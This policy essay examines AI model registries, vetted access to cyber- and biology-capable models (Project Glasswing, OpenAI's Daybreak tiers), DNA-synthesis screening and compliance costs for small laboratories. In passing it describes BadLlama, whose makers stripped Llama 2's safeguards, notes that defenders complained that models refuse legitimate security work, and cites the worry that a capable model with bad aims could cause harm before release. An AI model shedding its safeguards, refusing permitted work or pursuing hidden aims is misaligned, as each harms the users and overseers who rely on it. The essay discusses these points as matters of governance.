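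Osier can't read Larkfield's entry, but the office could tell Osier how many registered models had completed at least 12 break-ins, without naming them. This count could help Osier correct for the unilateralist's curse, though it would miss groups that had not yet finished their models.

A registry can also show whom to warn about a flaw. If a researcher found a jailbreak that exploited one feature of Heron 2's design, the office could look for other models with that feature and call their developers. But the registry would not list the organisations that a model might harm, so it would not have helped OpenAI find the right person at Services Australia.

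The entry can't show whether Heron 2 is safe. The model completed 14 simulated break-ins, but that does not establish how much damage criminals could do with it or whether Larkfield's filters would stop them. The official can still see that Larkfield trained the model on genetic sequences but ran no biology tests, and can ask the company why before 1 March. Larkfield could refuse to run those tests and still release the model.

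McKernon and colleagues also want registered models to carry a certificate and a logo, and they call one version of this a "stamp of approval". That is a poor name because many customers would assume someone had approved the model. A plain registration number would let customers check the entry without leading them to think the model had passed a test.

### What happened with clinical trials

Medical researchers register clinical trials partly to stop themselves from choosing a favourable measure after seeing the results. A heart trial might record deaths, strokes, blood pressure and other measures. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on each of ten independent measures, it has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of appearing to work on at least one. Registration makes researchers name their main measure in advance, so readers can compare the published paper with the entry.

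*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials funded by the US government's heart and lung institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main measure. Registration became a requirement around 2000, and of the 25 trials published afterwards, only two (8%) found one. Twelve of the later trials found a benefit on some other measure, which researchers might once have presented as the main result. Registration may not explain the whole fall, because ordinary heart care also improved and left new treatments less room to help.

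Researchers have been less reliable about reporting results after a trial ends. US law gives the sponsors of many trials a year to post results on the public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. Only 41% had reported on time, and 36% had still not reported. Regulators could have fined the sponsors more than $10,000 a day but had not fined anyone.

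An AI registry should copy the first part of this system. McKernon and colleagues would ask Larkfield to describe the tests it had already run. Larkfield could run ten hacking tests and report only the three with reassuring results, and officials could not easily find out about the other seven. If Larkfield had to register its planned tests before it finished training the model, officials could easily see which results were missing.

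The unreported trials show that a legal deadline achieves little if nobody enforces it. Voluntary reporting can fade even faster. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes how the number of technology companies publishing reports on matters such as government requests for users' data grew from six in 2012 to 88 by 2021. New voluntary reporting by the large platforms then fell steeply. Each company also chose its own statistics, and outsiders rarely had enough access to check them.

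New York can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information. This comes to $365,000 a year, or about 0.07% of revenue for the smallest company the law covers. For the same company, the EU's maximum fine would be at least $15 million. New York's law also allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a state spokesperson would not explain how the state would act against companies that fail to register. The state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November, so enforcement may still be strict.

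Hadfield and colleagues' proposed ban on using unregistered models could be more effective than small fines. A bank that risked a penalty for using Heron 2 would check the registry before signing a contract, and Larkfield would lose the sale if it had not registered the model. McKernon and colleagues compare this to the requirement that banks verify their customers' identities. The ban would do little about people who run models at home, but McKernon and colleagues agree that prosecuting them would be wasteful.

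### Ageing thresholds

Computing thresholds go out of date because developers learn to reach the same level of ability with less computing power. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the amount needed halves every eight or nine months. At the faster rate, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train in September 2024 would take an eighth as many, 1.25 × 10^25, two years later. The new model would fall below New York's threshold but not the EU's, and an equally capable model trained three months later could fall below both.

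A fixed capability threshold has the opposite problem. Many developers have now built models more capable than GPT-4, so a registry that used Hadfield and colleagues' original threshold would include many ordinary models.

McKernon and colleagues reply that governments should keep revising the thresholds and rely more on capability tests as these improve. The Commission can also designate a model that used unusually little computing power. A government could combine the two approaches, using computing power to decide which developers must run a few standard tests, and the test results to decide which of them must file a full entry. This would spare developers of harmless models most of the paperwork, though the computing threshold would still need to fall over time.

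### Secrets and thieves

Developers also worry that a registry would expose their trade secrets or show thieves which models are worth stealing. Governments do lose sensitive data, as in 2015, when hackers based in China breached the US government's personnel office, affecting 22.1 million records.

The best way to protect sensitive information is to collect less of it. McKernon and colleagues would ask only for a general description of a model's design, without enough detail for a competitor to copy it, and would not record the location of data centres. Neither proposal puts model weights in the registry. New York will leave contact details out of its public list of developers. It also lets companies remove trade secrets and security details from their published reports if they justify the cuts and keep records, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier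 AI Models*.

These measures answer most of the objection for models already on sale, since developers advertise what those models can do. The objection is stronger for unreleased models, because a thief who read an entry made during training would learn about a valuable model that few outsiders knew existed. But such an entry also gives officials more time to act, so early entries could contain only the developer's name, a contact and the planned tests, with the rest added just before release.

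### Models that nobody registers

Some dangerous models may never enter a registry. New York's law would not require a company with $400 million in revenue to register, even if it trained the most capable model in the world. The law also exempts some academic research. People who modify an open model could remove its safeguards cheaply, on their own computers, without telling anyone. McKernon and colleagues cite BadLlama, a version of Meta's Llama 2 whose makers removed the safeguards to show how easy it was.

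Hadfield and colleagues argue that registration would separate scrupulous developers from those who deserve a closer look. But a registry would list only the developers who complied, so officials would have to search for unregistered models, for instance by asking cloud providers about very large training runs or by checking popular download sites.

Small models and developers fall outside a registry mainly when its rules depend on revenue or total computing power. McKernon and colleagues propose a lower threshold for high-risk fields, which would cover a biology model trained with a thousandth of the computing power that triggers registration for a general-purpose model. The threshold has no revenue test, so it would also apply to a small company or a university.

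Officials can add an open model to the registry without the developer's help, because they can download and test it. If Osier published its weights and never registered, the office could write the entry itself. It could not track every modified copy, but it could record that people had removed the original's safeguards. The next developer to cite that model as a baseline would then have to include what the model can do without safeguards.

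## Who decides which users get a capability that is withheld from the public?

In 2026 the developer usually decides, by its own criteria, and the US government has a say in the most sensitive cases. Anthropic first gave its Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding flaws in software, to about 50 organisations and then gradually to more. OpenAI has a similar programme. Researchers have suggested since 2019 that a shared body could check users for many developers, but each company checks its own users. How much these limits on access protect the public depends on how soon somebody else releases a similar model to everyone.

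### Thirty research teams, checked by hand

In June 2019, researchers at the University of Washington released Grover, a model that could write fake news articles and was good at detecting them. They published the smaller versions and offered the largest, Grover-Mega, to research teams that applied. The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, by team member Rowan Zellers, reports that more than 30 teams received it.

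The researchers checked every applicant's details themselves, which took a lot of time. Zellers was also unhappy that they had set the rules alone, because another group with a larger model might choose different ones. He suggested that other researchers could study the code of a smaller model and vote on whether to release the larger one.

Zellers doubted that withholding Grover-Mega would stop a serious propagandist, who could train a larger model. Grover-Mega had cost only $35,000 to train. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues published it in full some months later. By then other groups had released large language models, and the team saw little harm in adding its own.

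### Shared vetting and structured access

One version of the shared vetting proposed by Ovadya and Whittlestone would use "release safety levels". A person or organisation that passed an audit could get all the material at a given level. For example, a bank's fraud researcher could pass one audit and then obtain every voice cloner at her level without applying to each laboratory. A looser version would let research groups form trusted communities with shared collections of models. This would be quicker to set up but would favour people who already knew each other.

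Shared vetting could also make it harder for the wrong person to get access. Suppose four laboratories have similar voice cloners, and a fraudster has a 10% chance of fooling each laboratory. If they check him independently, he has a 34% chance of getting at least one model (1 − 0.9^4), and he needs only one. With a single shared check his chance is 10%, although passing it would get him all four. The unilateralist's curse applies here too, because when laboratories check separately, the most credulous one determines whether he gets access.

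A wrong refusal does more harm to an honest applicant when it comes from a shared service. If each of the four laboratories has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing the bank's researcher, at least one will almost certainly accept her. If a shared service wrongly refused her, she could not get access from any of them, so the service would need a good appeals process.

Vetting people achieves less if they can copy what they receive. Any of the 30 teams could have passed Grover-Mega's weights to someone else, and the University of Washington could not have taken them back. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed that developers keep such models on their own servers and let people use them remotely. The developer would control who uses the system and for what, and would prevent users from modifying or copying it to get around those controls. A developer that did not want its model to diagnose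 patients could turn away applicants who planned that use, instead of removing medical text from the training data.

Shevlane argues that publishing only part of a system is a poor substitute. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT gave offensive replies, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with it unless they found replacement code online, which gave them full use of the model. Zellers expected that hosted access, which lets researchers query a model without seeing its weights, would either fail to prevent misuse or hinder research on defences. Shevlane responds that researchers can run some studies of a model's internal workings remotely if developers build the tools for it.

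Shevlane says that under structured access, developers could let others choose the users, or governments could regulate the choice. In *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology*, Stray, Ovadya and colleagues (2021) suggested how this might work for software that detects faked images and video. Forgers with access to a detector can keep altering an image until it passes, so wide access makes the detector less useful. Stray and colleagues proposed that organisations already familiar with a profession vouch for its members. First Draft, for instance, could help vet journalists. A small newspaper without access to the detector could send a suspicious video to an allied group that had access.

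### What a vetting service has to do

Suppose a firm that tests the security of hospital networks wants a model that will write working attacks. A vetting service would have five tasks:

- confirm that the firm exists and that the applicant works there;
- check that hospitals really do hire the firm to attack their networks, and that the work needs this model;
- set terms, such as which employees may use the model and on whose systems;
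- keep records of use, so that it notices if the firm starts attacking a bank that is not a client;
- withdraw access if the firm breaks the terms or a criminal takes over its account.

The last two tasks are much easier if the model stays on the developer's servers. These tasks also make customers uneasy, because a record of the firm's requests would show someone else where each hospital is weak.

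### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic began giving Claude Mythos Preview to organisations it had selected, under the name Project Glasswing. Nolan (2026) reported that day that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

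These organisations did not apply through a public call with published criteria. Anthropic explained its reasoning more fully in June, when it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including many that work in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of the new partners' software could be catastrophic, and that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving access.

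Some partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). One analyst at the consultancy Booz Allen reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that the firm said used to take a larger team several months. But the partners counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed.

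### The banks and agencies that waited

Most of the early complaints came from Europe. In late April, Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026) reported that several American banks had the model while European banks were still waiting. The Next Web reported that no European government had access either, and that the White House had spent weeks blocking Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations. The US government therefore had a role in choosing partners before the June executive order made it official.

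The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5, the next version, by 10 September (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). Tweakers' *Europese cyberwaakhond kan Mythos 5 na maanden vertraging testen* reports that testing was delayed by three months and that both Anthropic and the US government had restricted access. In Britain, a government AI adviser called the banks' lack of access a wake-up call, according to a report carried by Euronext. The report also included a suggestion that Britain build relationships with AI companies in countries such as China and France. Excluding friendly institutions can therefore send them to other developers, including some that publish their models' weights.

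A vice chair of the Federal Reserve said that American banks "of all sizes" had also expressed concern about access to Mythos, according to GARP (2026).

### Applying for access

OpenAI began with a more open process. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and announced in April that it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria", such as identity checks, and said it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves". But only vetted security companies, organisations and researchers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests.

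In August OpenAI divided access into two tiers (OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*). Defenders had complained that AI models refused too much of their legitimate work (Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026)). Anthropic followed in October with three tiers, open to applications.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|
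| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Finding and fixing flaws, analysing malicious software, responding to attacks | Organisations and adults |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Authorised attacks and research on flaws, with specialised models | Organisations |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Much the same as Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Authorised attacks and writing the tools for them | Organisations, up to 75 users each |
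| Anthropic Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users each |

Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the hospital-testing firm would apply for Red Team Access. It would give its registration number and show, for example, that it holds a recognised testing accreditation or has recently received credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof can show that it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers, advertises its services and has done recent work for a client. The hospital-testing firm would also have to attest to security measures such as background checks on staff.

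Approval would let the firm use the model on its own systems. It would need separate permission to test a hospital's network, and the hospital could receive the finished work but not use the model itself. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. It reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government.

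These rules are fairly concrete and much better than the guesswork of 2019, but Anthropic does not promise to accept a firm that meets them. A rejected firm can reapply after seven days, but the rules describe no appeal to anyone outside the company. OpenAI's criteria for Daybreak are vaguer and include the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is hard to reconcile with the promise of objective criteria. A large security company could demonstrate this ability more easily than a little-known two-person firm that does good work.

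Both companies vet users mainly to decide which safeguards to relax. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the company also keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse. Anthropic is developing a system that would run these checks on data that the customer stores, which would partly address the hospital's worry about records of its weaknesses.

### Biology, and the example of DNA suppliers

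Developers have begun to apply the same approach, often called managed access, to biology. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says that Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development because the answers could also help someone cause harm. In August 2026 the company was working with the US government on an access programme for life scientists and had enrolled its first participants. Researchers can now apply for Mythos through a Life Sciences Verification Program. It is separate from the security programme, so someone approved to test a hospital's network does not also get help with biology.

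Specialised biological tools, such as models that design proteins, are harder to manage this way if a university group makes them, because the group may have no staff to vet users and no servers to host the model for outsiders. A shared service could vet users and host the model on the group's behalf. It might let anyone design an enzyme for washing powder but require approval to redesign a protein from a dangerous virus.

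Companies that make DNA to order already decide which customers can buy dangerous sequences. Shevlane uses them as an example of structured access, because a customer gets the DNA without controlling the machine that makes it. A supplier compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks who is ordering it. If a vaccine laboratory orders part of a dangerous virus, the supplier can confirm that the laboratory exists and has a good reason to want it. If someone with a new email address and a residential delivery address orders the same part, the supplier can ask questions or refuse.

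Competing suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol. Each member keeps its own customers and makes its own decisions, but all promise to meet the same minimum screening standard. AI companies could copy this arrangement without creating a central vetting body.

Suppliers do not have to write their own screening software either. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit in Geneva, offers a free program called the Common Mechanism, and the SecureDNA foundation runs a free screening service. The remaining cost is mostly staff time to review flagged orders. If a supplier receives 10,000 orders a month, the software flags 1% of them and each flagged order takes half an hour to resolve, the work comes to 50 hours a month, or about a third of one person's job.

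The US government has encouraged screening through its research grants, as NIH did with recombinant DNA. In 2024 it issued a framework directing federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

### How much a head start is worth

Restricting a model works only until somebody else makes a similar one freely available. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the defector problem. Even if most developers agree to withhold a model, others may ignore the agreement and gain an advantage. Restriction can delay the access ratchet, but it cannot stop it unless everyone cooperates.

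Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute puts the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. By August, four months after Glasswing began, OpenAI was already delaying its Astra model because of the model's hacking ability.

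Suppose vetted users find all the flaws in their software on their first day of access and then fix half of the remaining flaws every *h* days. After *t* days, the share of flaws still unfixed is 0.5^(*t*/*h*).

| Time before a similar open model appears | Half fixed every 30 days | Half fixed every 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 79% |
| 120 days | 6% | 40% |
| 210 days | 0.8% | 20% |

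With a head start of 120 days, which matches Epoch's estimate, defenders who fix flaws quickly have about 6% of them left when criminals get a similar model, while slower defenders have about 40%. The slower defenders would need 360 days to get down to 6%, which is longer than either estimate of the gap. Helping organisations fix flaws faster may therefore do more good than trying to withhold the model for longer.

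The 30-day row also applies to an organisation that gets access three months late, which is about how long the EU's cybersecurity agency waited for Mythos 5. Even if such an organisation made repairs quickly, it would have half its flaws left.

The calculation generously assumes that all flaws are equally dangerous, that no new ones appear, that criminals cannot find any of them before the open model is released, and that repairs proceed at a steady rate. In practice, people tend to fix the easy problems first. A flaw counts as fixed only when everyone has installed the repair, which can take years for hospital equipment.

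Even 6% of flaws left open may be too many, because an attacker may need only one. If an organisation starts with ten flaws and each independently has a 6.25% chance of remaining open, the chance that at least one remains is 48% (1 − 0.9375^10).

Anthropic has not published the share of flaws fixed, so nobody outside the company can tell which column is closer to the truth for Glasswing. If all 129,000 reported flaws had been known on the first day, about 8,000 would remain unfixed after 120 days at the faster rate and about 51,000 at the slower one. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them, which is a reason to suspect that many partners are closer to the slower rate.

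The calculation is less encouraging for biology, where there is often no patch and four months is probably too short to develop and distribute a vaccine.

### Does restriction mainly favour incumbents?

If open models catch up before most flaws are fixed, the public will have gained little from the restriction, but the chosen companies will keep what they learned. Glasswing's launch partners included several of the richest companies in the world. Two other partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security services, and a smaller competitor could not offer its customers the same tool. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warned in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that early access could become a commercial advantage, and said the order had not defined the criteria for trusted partners.

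OpenAI's partner programme could strengthen this effect. It lets approved security companies build OpenAI's cyber models into their own products and services (OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*). Customers who could never pass the vetting themselves benefit, but a firm without approval may lose those customers to one that has it.

Defenders of the programmes can reply that large companies write the software that everyone else uses. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a village clinic is safer even if it never uses Mythos. The Linux Foundation's early access and the donations to open-source groups help people who pay nothing for their software. Access has also widened quickly. Six months after Glasswing began, an independent researcher could apply for Defense Access and expect an answer in about two days.

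This reply is persuasive for shared software. It is weaker for banks and public agencies that run their own programs, which Microsoft will not fix. It also does not address the complaint of small security firms, which is about competition. Anthropic's requirement that a smaller testing firm be at least a year old is a sensible way to keep out impostors, but it also excludes honest new firms.

Ovadya and Whittlestone recognised in 2019 that restricting research could concentrate power in a few groups. They suggested that outside organisations might manage common standards for release, which could reduce misuse without leaving the decisions to the largest developers. For vetted access, such an organisation could publish the criteria, hear appeals and report how many applicants the companies accept, by size and country. It could also arrange for vetted users to help applicants who are still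 waiting for approval, much as a group with a detector could check a suspicious video that someone sends it. A bank could then ask a vetted user to scan its software, and start fixing flaws before criminals had the same model.

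## What do these institutions cost a small laboratory?

Besides vetting users, a university group that wants to release a risky model would have to find time for review, testing and registration. Nobody seems to have measured what this would cost a small AI laboratory. The closest official figures are for the EU's rules on AI products, and range from about €100 to register a system to €330,000 to set up a quality management system from scratch. Many of these costs depend little on the developer's size, so they burden small groups most unless somebody else pays.

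### Where the time and money go

A laboratory that takes a model through these institutions could face six kinds of cost:

- staff time, for filling in forms, answering reviewers and checking users;
- fees, which a certifier, auditor or registry may charge;
- specialist testing, such as a virologist's assessment of what a biology model can do;
- legal advice, on contracts with testers and terms for users;
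- secure handling of results, because a report on how to misuse a model is itself dangerous;
- delay, while the laboratory waits for an answer.

To keep audits secure, Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers lend auditors monitored computers or supervise them on site. A company with a security department can do either, but a small research group may not have a lockable room.

Much of the cost is fixed, so it stays about the same however large the developer is. Reviewers need roughly as long to understand a model built by six people as one built by six hundred. A hypothetical $250,000 review would use 12.5% of a laboratory's $2 million annual budget, but only 0.0025% of a company's $10 billion annual budget. Even 20 such reviews a year would use only 0.05% of the company's budget.

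Delay is also harder on a small group than on a company. A company can move its staff to another product while it waits, but a researcher whose contract ends in June can't easily put off her main publication until September. The person who built the model often has to answer the reviewers as well, so her other research stops.

### Six researchers and one risky model

Suppose six university researchers have trained a model that redesigns the outer shells of viruses. Doctors could use these shells to carry genes into patients' cells, and could treat more people with a shell that the immune system doesn't recognise. The same change might make a natural virus harder to fight. The group has $1.2 million a year and wants other researchers to benefit from its work.

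The researchers first write down how someone could misuse the model and what they will do about it. Three reviewers question them and persuade them to offer the model through a server instead of publishing the weights. An outside virologist tests the model, and the group stores her report on a separate encrypted machine. A lawyer writes the terms of use. The group registers the model and opens applications. In the first year 200 people apply, and checking each applicant takes an hour and a half.

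The table compares doing all this alone with using shared services: a pool of reviewers, free public testing, standard contracts, and one organisation that vets users and hosts models for many laboratories. Every figure in it is invented.

| Task | Hours, alone | Fees, alone | Hours, with shared services | Fees, with shared services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the risks and plan safeguards | 40 | $0 | 20 | $0 |
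| Answer reviewers and revise the plan | 60 | $0 | 40 | $0 |
| Specialist testing | 80 | $60,000 | 30 | $0 |
| Legal advice | 20 | $12,000 | 5 | $2,000 |
| Secure storage of results | 60 | $8,000 | 10 | $0 |
| Registration | 10 | $0 | 3 | $0 |
| Vetting 200 applicants | 300 | $0 | 20 | $0 |
| Hosting the model and watching for misuse | 150 | $20,000 | 20 | $5,000 |
| Total | 720 | $100,000 | 148 | $7,000 |

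If an hour of staff time costs $60, the group spends about $143,000 (12% of its budget) working alone, compared with about $16,000 (1.3%) using shared services.

Planning and review take only 100 of the 720 hours. Vetting and hosting take 450, and this work continues for as long as people want to use the model and grows with its popularity. If 400 people applied every year, the group would spend 600 hours a year checking applicants, more than a third of a full-time job. Because the university group is giving the model away, it can't charge users for this work as a company would.

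Someone still has to pay for the shared services, but the total cost should fall because one organisation can vet a researcher once for several laboratories and use the same secure server for all of them. Much of that saving would disappear if the review board, the registry and the vetting service each required the same information on a different form.

### What the official estimates cover

The best-known figures on the cost of AI regulation come from a study that the think tank CEPS and two consultancies did for the European Commission before the AI Act became law. They estimated that compliance would cost up to 17% of an AI system's cost. Another think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, apparently applied that percentage to all AI spending in Europe and said the law would cost more than €30 billion by 2025. It also warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 to comply for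 a single product.

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) rejected both numbers. The 17% applied only to "high-risk" systems, such as software that grades students, which the study assumed were 10% of all AI systems. It applied in full only to companies that didn't already meet any of the requirements. The €400,000 was probably the sum of two estimates: up to €330,000 to set up a quality management system (a documented set of procedures for building and checking products) and €71,400 a year to maintain it. The lower estimate for setting one up was €193,000. A company that already has such a system doesn't pay for it again.

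According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff left this cost out of their assessment because most companies making AI systems already had such procedures. A firm that makes medical scanners may well have them, but a laboratory of six academics is much less likely to, and an average over established companies would hide what the academics would have to pay.

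Despite the correction, *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still cites both disputed numbers, the 17% and the €400,000, as evidence that people can't keep doing this work by hand.

The Commission published more detailed figures in November 2025, when it proposed to simplify the Act. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that registering a high-risk system takes two and a half hours at €40 an hour, which gives the €100 mentioned above. It estimates that documentation and providing information together cost about €8,000, and that lighter rules would save a medium-sized firm a quarter of that. The Commission says it has no reliable evidence for calculating savings from most of its other proposals.

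BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) lists prices for the outside inspection that some high-risk products will need. BSI, a standards and certification company, was still waiting for authorisation to carry out these inspections. A six-person firm would pay €6,535 to apply, at least €2,720 a year for management, €2,390 for each day spent on its quality system and €4,356 for each day spent on its technical documents, which take at least three days. If the quality system also took three days, the first year would cost €29,493, or about €23,600 after BSI's 20% discount for the smallest firms.

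This price covers only the inspection, and preparing for it costs more. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, a critical article, cites a German AI industry association's estimate of €300,000 a year, a third of it for staff. The association's members would benefit from weaker rules, so the estimate is probably towards the high end.

BSI also sells "dedicated" reviews of technical documents, which make the schedule more predictable, for €10,925 a day, two and a half times the standard rate. The researcher whose contract ends in June would probably value that predictability more than a large company would, but only the company could afford it.

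American estimates are no firmer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed regular reports from developers of the most advanced models. According to the forum post *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.*, the bureau expected these reports to take a total of 5,000 hours a year for at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each if there were 15. Three trade associations replied that this estimate was far too low. The chief executive of a payments company guessed that each developer would spend between $570,000 and $815,500 a year.

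The post also describes California's estimate that a risk assessment under its privacy law takes 120 hours in the first year, which costs $6,768 at $56.40 an hour. A business with nobody to do the work might hire a cybersecurity consultant at $148 an hour, which raises the cost to $17,760. Small organisations pay more per hour as well as a larger share of their budgets, because they have to buy expertise that large ones already have on staff.

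AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* instead asked three chatbots to estimate the hours, and two of them gave between 400 and 580 for the first year. Nobody checked these answers against real businesses, so they are weak evidence of the hours a business would actually spend. But the official method has a poor record too. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 official estimates of paperwork and found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

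All of these figures concern product rules, privacy rules or reports to the government. There appears to be no official estimate of the cost of a release review, of vetting users or of waiting for either.

### The price of testing a model

Running standard tests on a model once is fairly cheap. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) on eight sets of tasks at about $800. That is 0.04% of a $2 million budget.

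Repeated testing quickly becomes expensive. A group that tested 30 versions of its agent during development would spend $24,000. To show that its release added little marginal risk, it would also have to run the same tests on other people's models. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that running one set of software tasks once cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive model it considered, and warns that many practitioners can't afford to test often.

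Even well-supported researchers skip some tests because of cost. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a public comparison of AI agents, omits one model from one set of web-browsing tasks because the run would have cost about $20,000. The project spent about $40,000 in all, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), which concludes that cost now affects who can evaluate AI. *The Price of Progress* (2025) says that private firms with more capital have taken over some of the testing that universities can no longer afford.

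These tests measure how well an agent does ordinary work. Testing for danger needs specialists, and only rough prices are available. The most basic audit in Brundage and colleagues' plan would take 15% to 30% of a $2 million budget. They designed it for frontier developers and don't suggest that university groups buy the audit. They think automation and reusable equipment could lower the price, although auditors might spend the savings on more thorough tests as the stakes rise.

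Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some evaluators also want outside testing to begin while a developer is still training its model. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims could do harm before its release. A small laboratory could hardly afford several rounds of outside tests, but Hobbhahn's argument concerns models that can act by themselves. The virus-shell model only proposes designs, and the main danger before the group gives outsiders access is theft, so one good test before release would probably be enough.

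### What happened under accounting and data protection law

Other laws give a better idea of how small organisations respond to fixed costs. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to assess their own financial controls and to have an outside auditor check them. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office found that smaller companies spent a disproportionately large share of their revenue on compliance. Regulators repeatedly postponed the auditor's check for the smallest companies, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted those whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million. Their managers must still assess the controls.

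This exemption removed the most expensive part of the rule, which also protected investors from mistaken or dishonest managers. An AI rule with a similar exemption would let the six researchers judge their own model. They would save $60,000 on the virologist but lose the opinion they most need, because none of them is a virologist.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, applied to small app makers as well as large ones. Rebecca Janssen and three co-authors studied apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 and estimated that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones. Some of the lost apps may have had few users or handled personal data carelessly, in which case losing them did little harm. If small AI laboratories stopped releasing models after a review system began, it would be similarly unclear whether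 they were holding back dangerous work or just avoiding the paperwork.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites studies that found a 2.1% fall in technology firms' profits and a 26% reduction in stored data under the GDPR. Because data is a small part of most firms' costs, the reduction raised production costs by only 0.1% to 0.6%. The more robust finding is that small firms bore the cost, while large ones gained from the market concentration that followed. A regulation with a modest average cost can therefore still force a small organisation to close.

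### Thresholds, exemptions and subsidies

Lawmakers most often protect small developers by leaving them out of a law's scope. California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. A state department must advise California's legislature every year on whether to change the law's definitions. Illinois also uses a $500 million revenue threshold.

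These thresholds exempt almost every university laboratory, but they also miss the virus-shell model, which six people could train with no revenue and a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* reports that the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, made this objection to thresholds based on computing, warning that they could catch harmless large models and overlook smaller ones with real risks. The group usually argues for lighter regulation, but its objection is sound. McKernon and colleagues proposed one answer, a lower registry threshold for biology models.

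The trouble comes from using a developer's size to decide both whether its model needs a review and who pays for it. The need for a review should depend on the model's danger, and only the question of who pays should depend on the developer's size. Under that rule, the public would pay to review the six researchers' model, a large company with a dangerous model would pay for its own review, and a large company with a harmless model would skip the review.

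A small group must then spend time finding out whether its model is dangerous enough to need review. A short screening form would reduce that time. If 1,000 small groups each spent an hour answering questions such as whether they trained on data about viruses that infect people, and 1% went on to do the full 720 hours of work in the table, the total would be 8,200 hours, compared with 720,000 if all of them did the full work. The form would miss some dangerous models, particularly those whose makers didn't foresee a harmful use, so reviewers should also check a random sample of the groups it doesn't flag.

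| Remedy | What a small group saves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue or computing threshold | Everything | Misses small, dangerous models |
| Open-source exemption | Some or all paperwork | Favours the one kind of release that nobody can undo |
| Lighter tier | Part of the paperwork | May drop the outside check |
| Fee discount or waiver | Fees | Leaves staff time and delay |
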